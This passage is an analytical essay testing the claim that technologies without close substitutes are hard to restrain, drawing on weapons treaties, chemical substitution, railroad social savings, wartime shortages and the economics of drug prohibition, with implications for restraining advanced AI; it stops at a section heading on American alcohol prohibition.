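# Why technologies without a substitute are harder to restrain

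## The argument and where it comes from

Technological restraint means choosing not to develop, hold or use a technology, or limiting its use, despite being able to do more. Governments have tried it with chemicals, medicines and weapons, and some of their bans have lasted while others collapsed. One explanation is that a ban is harder to maintain when the technology has no substitute, meaning that people have no other way to get its benefits.

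Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, illustrate the point with nuclear energy and nuclear weapons. Governments regulate nuclear energy heavily, and the United States nearly gave it up. Barnett and colleagues think this was easy because people without reactors can still heat their homes and power their devices with coal, oil, natural gas or hydroelectricity, which work about as well and cost little more. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, because they are orders of magnitude more powerful than conventional arms. Barnett and colleagues argue that this helps explain why many countries built them and kept stockpiling them despite international efforts to limit their spread.

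The three write for Mechanize, a company with a commercial interest in automation. Their essay starts from the company's choice between building agents that take over whole jobs and building tools that assist workers, and it ends with a job advertisement for software engineers. The company gains if recruits and officials believe that nobody could stop full automation. This is a reason to check the argument closely, but hardly a reason to think it false. Naval officers and lawyers with nothing to sell made versions of it long before.

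The remark about substitutes is part of a larger argument by Barnett and colleagues. They hold that physical constraints and economic incentives have largely fixed the course of civilization, so humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever people choose. Part of their evidence is simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of an ocean, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost the same telephone on the same day in 1876. The rest comes from societies that developed separately. After more than 10,000 years apart, the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigated farming, street grids, currency and standing armies.

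This evidence supports the substitutes argument less than it first seems to, so the argument needs evidence of its own. The case of Hall and Héroult shows that stopping one inventor would not have stopped aluminium smelting, but nobody was trying to stop it, so the case doesn't show what a ban would have done. The convergence of separate societies even counts against the argument. Barnett and colleagues infer from it that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. If that were generally true, few technologies would have close substitutes, and nuclear energy, with four alternatives on their list, would be an exception.

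### Four premises and two conclusions

Barnett and colleagues do not lay the argument out step by step. To get from reactors and warheads to artificial intelligence, it needs something like the following:

1. People want the capability, meaning what a technology lets them do, and care little about the device that provides it.
2. Where a close substitute exists, a ban moves demand to the substitute. Where none exists, the demand remains and presses on the ban.
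3. Enough pressure makes the ban fail.
4. Advanced AI has no close substitute.

A close substitute works about as well as the original technology, costs about the same, and is available in time and at the scale needed. Pressure is anything that increases the losses or risks of restraint, such as a war, fear of an attack, a shortage or a rival's gain.

Premise 1 can be false, although it sounds like a truism. If a government wants a weapon for the prestige of owning it, another weapon with the same military effect will not satisfy it. Premise 2 describes the mechanism. A household that cannot buy nuclear electricity buys electricity from a gas plant instead and does not object to the rule. But a state that fears destruction and sees no other deterrent still wants nuclear weapons, even if it has signed a treaty against them.

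The main problem with the argument is the word "enough" in premise 3. If the only evidence of enough pressure is that the ban fell, the premise is true by definition and no historical case could count against it. Testing it requires a measure of pressure that does not depend on the outcome, such as the price buyers pay on an illegal market or the size of a rival's arsenal. Premise 4 is a factual claim about one technology, AI. Barnett and colleagues base it on the idea that a machine can in principle perform any task, so a nation without AI would fall behind in almost everything.

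The argument can support a modest or a strong conclusion. The modest conclusion is that a technology without a close substitute is harder to restrain, other things being equal. This allows exceptions and needs only premises 1 and 2 and a weaker version of premise 3, that pressure makes restraint more likely to fail. The strong conclusion is that nobody can forgo such a technology at all. For this, premise 3 must hold without exception and the pressure must actually arise. A single well-documented case of states permanently giving up an irreplaceable technology despite heavy pressure would refute the strong conclusion.

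Barnett and colleagues accept that governments may be able to delay or regulate a transformative technology, but think that forgoing it entirely "seems to be beyond our capabilities." They need this strong conclusion because they go on to say that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about. If restraint were merely difficult, there would be a third option, which is to accept the sacrifices it requires.

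They also say that prevention fails when a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", a condition separate from whether it has a substitute. Human cloning, which they grant looks like a real counterexample, has no obvious substitute. They explain the absence of cloning by saying that any competitive advantage would take decades or centuries to appear. So on their own account, the lack of a substitute is not sufficient, and the benefit must also be large and prompt.

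### Older forms of the argument

In 1899 the delegates to the Hague Peace Conference considered a promise not to fire shells designed to spread asphyxiating gas. Captain Alfred Mahan, a former president of the US Naval War College, opposed it for the United States. He cast the only vote against it, and Britain made its own consent conditional on unanimity. Holls (1900), a member of the American delegation, records Mahan's three reasons in *The Peace Conference at the Hague*. First, no gas shell was yet in practical use, so the delegates would be voting in ignorance of its effects. Second, people had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel and perfidious too, and armies and navies now used both without scruple. Third, it made little sense to object to gassing men when everyone accepted blowing the bottom out of an ironclad at midnight and drowning four or five hundred sailors.

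The conference adopted the promise anyway. The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* bound its parties only in wars among themselves. It released them as soon as a state outside the agreement joined one of the belligerents, evidently because the drafters foresaw that this would put pressure on the promise.

The strong conclusion goes back to Mahan's second reason. *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts 2015) takes as its epigraph a blunter remark Mahan made at the same conference, that people have always objected to new weapons as barbarous and that the weapons have eventually come into use anyway. Mahan generalizes from past cases without giving a mechanism, and he picks his examples, firearms and torpedoes, from the weapons that stayed in use. He never asked what else could do the work of a gas shell. His point about the ironclad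 suggests that torpedoes could, which weakens his case. If navies could already kill hundreds of men with a torpedo, gas shells added little at sea, and by premise 2 they should have been easy to give up.

In a 1928 book on aerial bombardment, M. W. Royse already gave a rough explanation of why states restrict some weapons and not others. Crootof (2015), a legal scholar, quotes him in a study that uses past weapons bans to judge the prospects of a ban on autonomous weapons. Royse noted that the delegates at The Hague had kept high explosive shells, shrapnel, mines and torpedoes, and had condemned expanding bullets, which he thought inefficient, and free balloons, which he thought useless. He concluded that states restrict a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness".

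Effectiveness is easy to confuse with the lack of a substitute, but a weapon can work very well and still be dispensable if another does the same job. Watts, a law professor, comes close to separating the two. He names six properties that affect whether states will accept rules on a weapon. He lists effectiveness first and thinks it may matter most. The others are the weapon's novelty, how widely armies have deployed it, whether field hospitals can treat the wounds it causes, how far it threatens the existing military and social order, and its notoriety with the public. He then divides effectiveness into access, the ability to reach enemy forces that were out of reach before, and dominance, the ability to win battles or wars outright.

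His example of access is the incendiary weapon. Burning liquid can reach soldiers in trenches and bunkers. Gas can too, but it lingers, costs more, acts slowly and may blow back on the side that released it. Despite long campaigns against incendiaries, states have agreed only to limit their use where civilians are concentrated, and armies may still lawfully use them on enemy troops. Watts attributes this largely to access that other weapons can hardly match. This is effectively premise 2, since the poor quality of the alternatives protects the incendiary. His example of dominance is nuclear weapons.

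Crootof makes the separation explicit. She lists eight traits that seem to raise a ban's chances:

- the weapon causes unnecessary suffering;
- it is inherently indiscriminate;
- it is ineffective;
- other means exist for the same military objective;
- the prohibition is clear and narrow;
- earlier rules cover the same or a similar weapon;
- the public and civil society are engaged;
- enough states, and the right ones, are committed.

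She finds that most failed bans were aimed at extremely effective weapons that were, at least at the time, unique in the destruction they could cause or the goals they could accomplish. She also cites a clear statement of premise 1 by another writer, Hauptman, who remarks that states accept laws about methods more readily than laws about outcomes, because laws about methods don't make them feel they have lost a legitimate route to victory.

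Her standard example is the ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently. Armies can often get the same result with lasers that dazzle for a short time, so they give up less military advantage by accepting the ban. The alternative also changes the moral case, because permanent blindness is unnecessary when temporary blindness is enough. A substitute may therefore weaken the demand for a weapon and also strengthen public objection to it, an effect that premise 2 leaves out.

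It is hard to know how much of the ban's success to credit to the dazzler. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, merges her traits with Watts's into a list of twelve. The blinding laser meets many of them, including narrow wording, predictable effects and no use in combat before the ban, so this case cannot show which of them made the ban succeed. Crootof does not try to weigh them, and warns that she risks oversimplifying. Watts concedes that political, cultural or religious factors may outweigh anything about the weapon itself, and that timing and personalities can decide the outcome.

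Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, build on both schemes but arrange the factors differently. They first ask whether states want to restrain a weapon, which depends on its military value weighed against its perceived horribleness. Unique capability adds to military value, which they consider the most important factor. Horribleness may consist in the injuries a weapon inflicts, the civilians it kills or the instability it creates. They then ask whether restraint is feasible, which depends on how clear the line is between what is permitted and what is banned, whether states can comply in practice, whether they can check on one another, and how many of them must agree.

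This arrangement weakens the strong conclusion. If horribleness can outweigh military value, then states can restrain a useful weapon. Scharre and Lamberth find that most successful bans concern weapons of little use, but they call it "oversimplified" to infer that states cannot ban anything useful. Their chief exception is chemical weapons, which at the least force an enemy to fight in gas masks. The feasibility questions also complicate the modest conclusion. A ban can collapse because nobody can verify it, even where good substitutes exist, so a collapse alone is not evidence that people lacked an alternative.

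All three schemes give great weight to effectiveness or uniqueness, but their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be. The scholars draw on much the same cases, from the crossbow through submarines and gas to land mines, and Scharre and Lamberth start from the other two schemes. All of the scholars also grade the weapons knowing how each attempt at restraint turned out. Watts classes chemical weapons as minimally or questionably effective, and so takes their ban as support for his scheme, whereas Crootof says they have proved useful in many situations and treats the ban as an exception. Almost any outcome can be made to fit unless scholars judge a weapon's usefulness and its possible substitutes on evidence from before the ban.

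### Kinds of restraint and what it means for them to hold

The argument is about bans, but states also restrain technologies in milder ways. Scharre and Lamberth distinguish controls on access to a technology, bans on weapons made with it, limits on the number of those weapons, and rules on their use in war. Delay is a fifth kind of restraint, and Barnett and colleagues concede that it is possible.

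| Kind | What the parties undertake | Example | It holds when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Not to develop, make, stock or use the thing | Land mine treaty, 1997 | Those with the means and a motive go without |
| Cap | To keep no more than an agreed quantity | Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Stocks stay under the ceiling |
| Limit on use | To use it only in certain ways or against certain targets | Early 20th-century rules on submarines | Users respect the line in war as well as in peace |
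| Control of spread | To keep the underlying technology from others | Nuclear non-proliferation treaty | Fewer acquire it than otherwise would have |
| Delay | To wait, for a fixed or open period | Five-year ban on bombing from balloons, 1899 | It comes into use later than it otherwise would have |

Treaty signatures are a poor guide to whether any of these holds. Crootof counts a ban as successful only if states enact it and use the weapon less as a result. She would not count a ban that most of the world had ratified but the weapon's makers and users had not. Scharre and Lamberth place success on a spectrum, since even the best agreements have violators, and they include tacit restraint with no treaty behind it. Delays and controls on spread are harder to judge than the rest, because one has to estimate what would have happened without them.

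A cap or a limit on use leaves the owner with some of the capability, so by premise 2 it should meet less resistance than a ban when no substitute exists. Watts observes that states have occasionally accepted rules on the use of widely deployed weapons that they refused to ban. Yet Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans have typically lasted better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others. They attribute this to clarity, since "no gas" is easier to follow and to police than a list of permitted targets. Another explanation is that states agree to complete bans mainly on weapons they can spare and settle for partial rules on those they cannot, in which case partial rules have a poor record because of the weapons states applied them to. For a technology without a substitute, the first explanation implies that a complete ban would be more likely to succeed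 than partial rules, while the second implies that states would probably never sign one.

Barnett and colleagues discount the absence of human cloning because only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. That may be fair for cloning, but applied generally, this reasoning would make the strong conclusion untestable. Every surviving ban would count as a postponement, so no observation could show that people had forgone a technology. A usable test has to fix the period in advance and consider how much pressure there was to break the ban during it. A ban that survives five years of war in which someone has much to gain by breaking it is stronger evidence than one that survives thirty years without such pressure.

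## What counts as a substitute

Whether a technology has a substitute depends on what people use it for. Coal can replace nuclear power for a household that wants heat, but not for a navy that wants submarines to stay underwater for months. One therefore has to identify the technology's function, the job it does for its user, before looking for a substitute.

In chemicals policy, *Advancing Safer Alternatives Through Functional Substitution* (Tickner, Schifano and colleagues, 2015) points out that firms choose a chemical because it does a particular job at an acceptable cost, not for the molecule itself. This is premise 1 applied to factories. The paper also notes that one substance may do several unrelated jobs. Formaldehyde glues building products, preserves tissue in medical laboratories and thickens nail polish. It makes little sense to ask whether formaldehyde has a substitute, because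 there might be a good one for the glue and none for the preservative.

### Three levels of substitution

Tickner and colleagues look for alternatives at three levels:

- **Chemical function:** another substance with the same relevant property.
- **End use function:** another material, product or process that gives the same result without such a substance.
- **Function as service:** another way of meeting the need behind the product, which includes asking whether the need is real.

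Shops often print till receipts on thermal paper, which contains a dye and a developer. The developer is commonly bisphenol A (BPA), which passes protons to the dye and so brings out the colour. BPA also acts like the hormone oestrogen, so regulators might want to ban it. Whether it has a substitute depends heavily on the level at which they look for one.

Bisphenol S (BPS) is an obvious substitute for BPA at the level of chemical function, because paper makers can use it as a developer in much the same way. But its structure is similar to BPA's, and Tickner and colleagues warn that it may be about as oestrogenic. A ban on BPA would therefore be easy to comply with but might not protect anyone. If the regulator also wants the developer to be safe, chemists have the harder task of finding a proton donor that is unlikely to bind to oestrogen receptors.

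The other two levels offer more options. In their talk *Functional Substitution*, Tickner and Schifano (2014) suggest redesigning the receipt paper so that the image forms in another way. They also ask whether shops need printed receipts at all, since customers who want a record could receive it electronically. A shop that emails its receipts no longer needs BPA for them, even if no chemical has been proven a safe replacement.

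People arguing about a ban can define the technology's function to suit their case. Opponents will describe it narrowly, as a developer for this kind of paper, and supporters will describe it broadly, as a record of sale. The broad description allows more alternatives, but some of them require more people to change what they do. A chemist working alone can swap one developer for another, whereas electronic receipts need new equipment in shops and some cooperation from customers. A description can also be so broad that everything has a substitute. If the function of a medicine is "to make life better", a holiday could count as a substitute even if it doesn't treat the illness.

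The best guide to what counts as a substitute is probably what users accepted before anyone proposed a ban. If some shops already sent receipts by email and kept their customers, it is fair to say that customers wanted a record of sale. Similarly, a state that wants a weapon only for protection might accept a security guarantee, meaning another state's promise to defend it, if it believes the promise.

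### How close a substitute has to be

An alternative that fails badly on performance, cost, scale or time isn't a substitute, even if it does well on the other three. When many patients need treatment, a cheap and excellent drug isn't a substitute if its makers can treat only ten of them, or if it won't arrive for five years.

A substitute's performance has to be judged in use. Adner and Kapoor (2016), in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, distinguish how well a technology works as its makers develop it from how well it works for the people who use it. An electric car may have a fine battery and still be a poor replacement for a petrol car if its driver cannot find a charging station. Adner and Kapoor studied ten new generations of lithography equipment, the machines that print circuits onto chips, between 1972 and 2009. Each generation outperformed the leading one, and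 customers knew about it and were eager for better machines. Even so, some generations took over quickly, some slowly and some not at all. Adner and Kapoor explain the differences by how far the surrounding equipment lagged behind the new machine and how much room engineers had to keep improving the old one. A laboratory demonstration is therefore weak evidence that users could switch, and even weaker evidence of when they could do so.

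A substitute can work well and still be inadequate because there isn't enough of it. During the First World War, Germany could no longer import natural nitrates, which it needed for both explosives and fertilizer, so its factories made synthetic ones. These worked well, but there wasn't enough for both uses. Broadberry and Vonyó report in *Blockading Britain and Germany during World War 1* (2025) that the authorities gave nitrates to the munitions factories, and that the resulting lack of fertilizer was one reason German harvests fell.

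### Two ways to measure it

Economists often measure how closely one good substitutes for another by cross-price elasticity, the percentage change in purchases of one good when the price of the other rises by one per cent. If the price of butter rises by 10 per cent and people buy 5 per cent more margarine, the cross-price elasticity is 0.5. Buyers treat the two goods as substitutes if the number is positive, but not if it is near zero.

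American competition authorities apply similar reasoning to technologies. *Technology Markets* (Williams, 2007), a presentation archived by the US Department of Justice, quotes official guidelines under which a technology's close substitutes are those that significantly limit its owner's market power. If licensees would switch to another technology when the owner raised the fee, that other technology is a substitute.

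Cross-price elasticity is a weak guide to the effects of a ban. Economists usually estimate it from modest price changes, but a ban is more like a price nobody can pay. The buyers who switch after a 10 per cent rise are those who find switching easiest, and their behaviour reveals little about the buyers who would switch last. Many weapons also have no useful market price.

Whether people keep buying a product when its price rises isn't enough to establish whether it has substitutes. Williams lists the conditions that Alfred Marshall, the Victorian economist, gave for manufacturers to keep buying an input when its price rises. A lack of substitutes is one, but another is that the input makes up a small part of the total cost. A carmaker might ignore a doubling in the price of a screw even if five other screws would fit.

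Social saving measures the stakes more directly. It is the extra cost of getting the same output by the next best means if the technology did not exist. Suppose people buy 1,000 units a year at 10 each, and the next best means costs 12 a unit. Without the technology they would pay 2 more per unit, so the social saving is 2,000 a year. If the next best means costs 60 a unit, the social saving is 50,000 a year, five times what people spend on the technology. An alternative exists in both cases, but a ban would cost people 25 times as much in the second.

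These figures assume that people keep buying 1,000 units whatever the price, but real buyers can buy less. Someone who values a unit at 25 will not pay 60 for it. They will go without and lose the 15 they gained by buying at the old price of 10, instead of paying 50 more. Social saving is therefore an upper bound on what buyers lose. The table shows the difference when buyers purchase 14 fewer units for each 1 added to the price.

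| | Next best means at 12 | Next best means at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Social saving, if people still buy 1,000 units | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| Units people actually buy at the higher price | 972 | 300 |
| Extra payment for those units | 1,944 | 15,000 |
| Loss on the units they give up | 28 | 17,500 |
| Total loss to buyers | 1,972 | 32,500 |

The correction hardly matters when the substitute is close, but when it is poor, the social saving overstates the loss considerably, here by more than half. The bound also holds only if the substitute's price is right. If the substitute costs 12 only because few people use it, and would cost 20 if everyone did, the true loss could be well above 2,000.

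### Fogel's railroads

In the best-known use of social saving, the economic historian Robert Fogel asked in 1964 what the United States would have lost in 1890 if nobody had invented the railroad. Historians had often assumed that American growth depended on it. In Fogel's alternative America, goods travelled by river and canal, and wagons carried them to and from the water. He allowed for canals that nobody had dug but that people would have had reason to dig without railroads.

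According to National Review, Fogel estimated that without railroads, farming would have been profitable only within about forty miles of navigable water, because wagons were so expensive, and that 76 per cent of farmland lay within that distance of existing or abandoned waterways. The Minneapolis Fed reports that he put the railroads' total contribution in 1890 at no more than 5 per cent of gross national product. If this is right, water and wagon transport were, on average, a fairly close substitute for railroads, although farmers on the other 24 per cent of the land had no such substitute.

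The main criticism of Fogel's estimate is that it leaves out how cheap transport changed what people produced and where. He took the shipments of 1890 as given and asked what it would have cost to move them by other means. But railroads also let factories sell to distant towns, and labour and capital moved to places that used them better. ITIF (2020), a technology policy institute in Washington, describes a National Bureau of Economic Research study that tries to include these effects. Using county and industry data from 1860 to 1880, the study finds that doubling a county's access to railroads raised its manufacturing productivity by 43.2 per cent. It puts the loss without railroads at 24.8 per cent of GDP in 1890, about five times Fogel's maximum.

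Social saving is an upper bound on the loss to people who pay for transport. Most of the larger figure comes from changes elsewhere in the economy, so the two figures are consistent with that bound. Both losses matter to a country, but they may not create equal political pressure against a ban. Shippers know what they pay for freight and would complain if a ban raised the price, whereas nobody lobbies for factories that a ban would keep from opening.

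Fogel's method is also hard to apply to bans, because he compared an America that had railroads with one that had never had them and had therefore spent decades improving its waterways. A government that prohibited railroads in 1890 would have had to rely on the canals that existed that year. People can lose much more by giving up a technology than by never having had it, because they have built their lives around it and the alternatives have not been developed.

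### Olson's objection

The economist Mancur Olson thought people habitually overlook substitutes. In *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963), he asked how Britain, which depended heavily on imported food, came through the Napoleonic Wars and both world wars without famine. As a VoxEU column on his work explains, Olson argued that no good, not even food, is a necessity in itself, and that only some of its uses are necessary. Grain makes bread, but it also makes beer and feeds cattle, so a country that loses part of its grain can give up some beer and beef.

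If he was right, almost nothing is indispensable, so the substitutes argument would apply to few technologies.

The First World War is his most striking case. Britain entered it more dependent on imported food than Germany, producing only 35 per cent of its own food while Germany produced about 80 per cent. By the end of 1916 the German navy believed it could force Britain out of the war within six months by sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month. In April 1917 submarines sank more than 850,000 tons. Yet Broadberry and Vonyó show that average food consumption in Britain never fell below the standard requirement of 3,300 calories a day for a working man, counting women and children as fractions of a man.

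The British managed this through many small substitutions. They put off building houses and factories, which freed ships that would have carried timber and steel. They bought more from North America and less from Australasia, so each ship could make more voyages. Millers extracted more flour from the grain, and the government restricted brewing. Farmers ploughed up pasture, because an acre of wheat or potatoes feeds more people than an acre used for cattle. Total imports fell by 7 million tons between 1916 and 1917, from 44 million.

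Before the Second World War, Britain imported more than three-quarters of its wheat, fats, butter, cheese and sugar. By 1942, according to VoxEU, food imports had fallen to half the rate of the war's first months, but calories per person had stayed about the same.

Food is perhaps an easy case, since people can eat many things. Olson also studied ball bearings, which Allied analysts considered essential to German arms production. Between August and October 1943, American bombers largely destroyed the factories around Schweinfurt, which held about half of Germany's ball bearing capacity, but war production hardly changed. German manufacturers had been using ball bearings in many machines where plain bearings would do, so they switched those machines to plain bearings and kept the ball bearings for machines that needed them. Meanwhile, they rebuilt the lost capacity in scattered places that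 were harder to bomb.

Not all of this is evidence for substitution. Britain also protected its supply with convoys, which brought 99 per cent of some 16,700 sailings through safely, and American shipyards replaced the lost ships. The ball bearing case is harder to dismiss, because experts with every reason to get the answer right had called the bearings essential when their users could do without many of them.

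But Olson was writing about losing part of a supply. A country that loses half its ball bearings can keep the other half for the uses that matter most. A ban without exemptions takes away the whole supply, even for uses that have no substitute. Olson himself thought that attacks on supply failed mainly where the economy was rich, so that every good had plenty of inessential uses, and where enough of the good remained for the essential ones.

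Substitutes can also come too late. Germany had little oil of its own, so it had spent years before the Second World War building plants that made fuel from coal. The Allies bombed these plants repeatedly in the summer of 1944, and in August Germany lost access to Romanian oil. It had no time to develop another substitute, and by December its offensive in the Ardennes depended on capturing Allied fuel.

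Even the British success depended partly on timing. The government set up its Food Production Department around the end of 1916, and the great harvests came in 1918. The submarines did the most damage in April 1917, before most of that grain was planted. The convoys, which started in May, probably gave farmers the time they needed.

Adaptation also brings hardship. Harrison (2023), in *Economic Warfare*, describes how Germans under blockade replaced cotton with wood fibre, butter with vegetable fats and coffee with ground acorns. By 1917 and 1918 they were nearing the limit of what they could replace, and hunger and disease were killing people, while nobody in Britain starved. Broadberry and Vonyó attribute only about 28 per cent of the fall in German food consumption to lost imports, and the rest to the collapse of German farming. The hunger is therefore poor evidence of what the blockade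 could do on its own, but it shows that a country may run out of acceptable substitutes.

Olson's work therefore does more to change what "no substitute" should mean than to defeat the argument. People can usually do something else, so the phrase has to mean that the alternatives would leave them much worse off or would arrive after the damage was done. Social saving gives a rough figure for how much worse off they would be, and judging whether an alternative would arrive in time requires a timetable.

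### Substitutes that help a ban and substitutes that defeat it

Neither country had chosen to do without imports, so the blockades were not cases of restraint. They more closely resemble the controls some states use to keep a technology from others. Substitutes make those controls less effective, whereas they make restraint easier.

The Allies tried to make Germany run short of explosives, in part by stopping its imports of natural nitrates. German factories then made ammonia by the Haber-Bosch process, which chemists had developed just before the war, and turned it into explosives. Germany no longer needed the controlled input and kept the capability the Allies were trying to deny it.

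A substitute can be a new supplier as well as a new input. When the First World War closed Germany's North Sea ports, its trade moved to the Netherlands and Scandinavia. The northern neutrals' share of British re-exports trebled in the first six months of the war, and the British suspected that many of these goods were going on to Germany. The Allies had to negotiate limits on what the neutrals could import, and Harrison dates a comprehensive blockade only from April 1917, when the United States entered the war.

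A substitute for a technology's benefit makes restraint easier. A shop with electronic receipts has no need for receipt paper coated with BPA, and a state that trusts its ally's promise to defend it has less reason to want its own bomb. A substitute for a controlled input or supplier makes restraint harder, because people can use it to make what the controls were meant to prevent. For example, a state that finds another source of bomb-making equipment is harder to stop. Premise 2 is only about substitutes for the benefit. Anyone who counted both kinds together might find no relation between substitutes and the success of bans, because the opposite effects could cancel out.

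Whether a substitute helps a restraint depends on the restraint's purpose. BPS helps if the purpose is to get rid of BPA, because it provides the same benefit. If the purpose is to keep oestrogen-like chemicals off people's hands, BPS lets paper makers obey the rule while continuing the harm.

Controls on inputs can be useful even when a rival can evade them, because evasion may delay the rival or leave it with less to spend on other things. *Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work?* (Broadberry and Harrison, 2025) draws on three centuries of blockades and sanctions and finds that the targets regularly adapted, but that adapting took substantial resources. Germany's production of synthetic explosives, for example, deprived its farmers of fertilizer.

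### Deciding before the outcome

Saying that a ban collapsed because there was no substitute can be as circular as appealing to "enough" pressure, if the collapse is the only evidence that no substitute existed. If the ban had held, the same person could have said that a substitute must have existed, and could surely have found one by drawing on Olson.

In October 2025, Luke Drago made a charge of this kind against Barnett and colleagues in *Technocalvinism*. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, a company building AI that works on behalf of individual people, so he has a commercial interest in the opposing view. He notes that they first say technologies appear almost spontaneously once their prerequisites exist, and later limit the claim to technologies with a decisive advantage. He calls the result unfalsifiable, because whenever people could have developed something and did not, a defender can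 reply that it must not have been decisively important. He says their judgement of a technology's usefulness "merely flows from the order it was developed."

Drago's charge is about advantage, but it applies equally to substitutes. It is only partly fair to Barnett and colleagues. Physicists could compare nuclear weapons with conventional ones without waiting to see how any treaty fared, and the prices of coal and gas are on record whatever happened to reactors. The charge has more force against their treatment of human cloning. They had no need to make speed a condition until they met a technology that people had left alone, even though anyone could have predicted that a clone would take two decades to grow up.

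Some evidence that could answer the charge already exists for chemicals, because officials have assessed substitutes without waiting to see how a ban turned out. Massachusetts officials identified the main uses of five hazardous chemicals and compared the safety, cost and technical feasibility of alternatives in 16 categories of use. *Alternatives assessment frameworks* (Jacobs, Malloy and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the methods for such studies and found that they agree on the general steps but have gaps, including in how to weigh the results and handle missing data. Two competent teams might therefore disagree, but each would have made its judgment before a ban, so the ban's outcome could prove it wrong.

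For weapons, one could look at trials, budgets and war plans from before the negotiations to see what an army expected to use if it lost the weapon. Earlier shortages also show what people did when they had to manage with less. Such evidence makes the argument testable. It would be weaker if bans often collapsed even though people had already tested cheap and plentiful alternatives, or if bans often survived heavy pressure where nobody had found an alternative.

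Predictions made before the event can still be wrong. In 1899 the Russian banker Ivan Bloch expected England to run out of food three months into a major war. In 1916 German admirals expected this to take six months, and in 1943 Allied analysts thought that German industry could not spare its ball bearings. All of them underestimated how well people would adapt. A price, a trial or a record of what people did in the last shortage is therefore better evidence than an expert's assurance that there is no substitute. Whether a technology has a substitute can also change over time. Drago points out that fossil fuels long had no good substitute, and that renewable energy became one after governments and investors had paid to develop it. An assessment has to state the date by which people would need a substitute, and count only those they could have by then.

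## How unmet demand wears down a ban

A ban usually makes a product more expensive, harder to find or riskier to sell, but rarely makes it disappear. Buyers then decide whether it is still worth getting. Economists measure their response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by one per cent. It is usually high when buyers can switch to a close substitute and low when they cannot.

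Suppose people buy 1,000 units of a product a year at a price of 10, and enforcement then doubles the price. If the price elasticity of demand is the same at every price, annual purchases become 1,000 divided by 2 to the power of the elasticity.

| Elasticity | Units sold at 20 | Change in quantity | Sellers' revenue | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 707 | −29% | 14,140 | +41% |
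| 1 | 500 | −50% | 10,000 | none |
| 2 | 250 | −75% | 5,000 | −50% |

When the elasticity is 2, sellers sell fewer units and take in less money, so they have less to spend on protecting the trade. When it is 0.5, most of the buying continues, and sellers take in 41 per cent more than before the ban. They can spend the extra on hiding places, bribes and new smuggling routes.

Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, build a theory of prohibition on this effect, with illegal drugs as their example. They assume that many suppliers compete, that each unit costs the same to supply however many they sell, and that the state mainly punishes suppliers. Competition then pushes the price down to the expected cost of a unit, including the cost of sometimes getting caught. In their notation this gives

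P = (c + A)(1 + θ) + θF

where c is the cost of supplying a unit legally, A is what the seller spends on avoiding the police, F is the penalty per unit, and θ is the odds of getting caught.

For example, suppose a drug would cost 10 a unit if it were legal. Under a ban, sellers spend another 2 a unit on hiding it, and the police catch one unit in five and impose a penalty of 20 on each unit caught. Sellers then break even at a price of 20, double the legal price. Of the added 10, 2 covers hiding, 3 covers confiscated goods and 5 covers penalties. A seller who is never caught spends only 12 a unit and so makes a profit of 8. If the state doubles the penalty and nothing else changes, the price rises to 25, which reduces drug use but also raises that seller's profit to 13 a unit.

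Sellers in this model make no profit on average, so everything buyers spend goes toward producing, smuggling and distributing the drug and the costs of punishment. Becker and colleagues conclude that when the elasticity of demand is below 1, stricter enforcement draws resources into the trade even as consumption falls. Stricter enforcement also costs the state more, because many sellers remain to be caught.

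Becker and colleagues conclude that if the price elasticity of demand is below 1 and society gains anything from an extra unit, the best policy is to leave the market alone, even if the state could catch sellers for free. Enforcement would reduce consumption that benefits society and raise the total cost of supplying the rest. At an elasticity of one-half, about the middle of the estimates for drugs, prohibition is worthwhile only if the harm from an extra unit is more than twice what its user would pay for it. Becker and colleagues warn that these estimates are unreliable, because data on illegal prices and quantities are scarce, and that users of addictive goods respond more to price in the long run.

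Premise 3 needs an independent measure of pressure, and spending on the illegal market provides one. But the model does not predict that a ban under heavy pressure will end. Every American president from Richard Nixon up to the time of the paper fought a war on drugs and none claimed victory, yet the main prohibitions survived, so a government can apparently tolerate a large illegal trade for decades.

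Addiction can keep elasticity low even where substitutes exist. Elasticity also changes with price. In the earlier example, where people bought 14 fewer units for each 1 added to the price, their spending would rise until the price reached about 41, then fall to zero at about 81. A moderately enforced ban may therefore finance more evasion than a severe one.

Instead of banning a drug, a state could legalize and tax it. Becker and colleagues argue that this could reduce use by more than the best possible prohibition, because the treasury collects the money that illegal sellers would otherwise spend on avoiding arrest. The state would still have to punish untaxed sellers enough to keep them from undercutting legal ones. The comparison also assumes that legalization does not increase demand, and they admit that the evidence on this is unclear. If they are right, a limit can work better than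 a ban where substitutes are poor. A limit is less useful for a weapon that could do unacceptable harm in a single use.

### Five routes around a ban

Buyers with money are only one source of pressure. A state that wants a forbidden weapon may have no market to buy it in, but it can change or reject the rule. Pressure can act on a ban in at least five ways:

- **Evasion:** people break the rule secretly, and it stays on the books.
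- **Exemption:** the authorities permit particular uses or users, as many chemical laws do.
- **Refusal to join:** a state that expects to need the technology never accepts the rule, as the United States refused the 1899 promise on gas shells.
- **Withdrawal:** a party leaves lawfully, as some arms treaties allow, or a legislature repeals its own ban.
- **Open breach:** a party breaks the rule publicly while it still applies, often pleading necessity or an enemy's earlier violation.

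Exemptions, smuggling and campaigns for repeal can replace one another. A generous exemption gives people less reason to smuggle or to campaign for repeal, so a ban with many exemptions may last longer but restrain less. Counting only repeals and open breaches therefore misses much of the pressure from unmet demand, including pressure on states that never signed.

### Alcohol in the United States

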